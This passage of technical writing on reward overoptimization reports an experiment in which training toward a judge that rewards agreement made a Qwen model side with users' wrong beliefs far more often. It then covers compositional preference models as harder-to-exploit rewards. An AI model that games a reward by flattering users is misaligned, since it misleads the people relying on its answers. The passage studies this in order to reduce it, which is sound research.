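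A second experiment computed the tilted targets exactly, so training error played no part. A Qwen model answered 58 trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. Before tilting, it was wrong 3.1% of the time. Tilting towards a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, with β = 0.25, raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 base-model labels left the error above 33%, while 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%. However, there were only 116 possible answers, few enough to label them all.

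### Building the reward from simpler questions

Another approach is to make the reward harder to exploit. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate each answer on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and sufficient detail. They added the answer's length and fitted one coefficient per feature to human choices between pairs of answers. The reward is the weighted sum Σ_c λ_c·r_c(x, y), where r_c is the value of feature c and λ_c is its coefficient. Tilting by this reward would give a target of the same exponential form as the one for distributional constraints, but with coefficients fitted to people's choices instead of desired averages.

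A standard reward model has billions of parameters that can fit accidental patterns in the data, while this one has 14 coefficients. To test whether having fewer parameters helps, Go and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the truth and trained new reward models on its choices. They then used each new model to pick the best of n answers, and measured the rank correlation between its average scores and the true ones as n increased. The table shows the results on two datasets of human preferences.

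| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Features rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Features rated by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard model based on Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The last two rows are the fairer comparison, since both use the same 3-billion-parameter model and n goes up to 256 answers. Selection was weaker in the GPT-3.5 version, where n was at most 16.

Go and colleagues also had Claude 2 compare the best of 16 answers with a randomly chosen one. On HH-RLHF, answers selected by the Flan-T5 features won 74.2% of the time, against 58.8% for the standard model. A single helpfulness rating reached 70.7%, so most of the gain came from asking a language model for a rating, not from combining several features. On SHP, the difference between the two was smaller than the standard errors.

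Neither this study nor the work on heavy tails and envelope sampling measures overoptimization under forward KL. Go and colleagues selected among finished answers, Kwa and colleagues analysed KL penalties and thresholds, and Dandapanthula and colleagues used DPO and exact targets. A direct test would use DPG to train models towards increasingly strict targets defined by one reward model, then score their outputs with a more reliable one. Running PPO with the same rewards and comparing the two methods at equal distances from the base model would show whether forward KL makes any difference to overoptimization.
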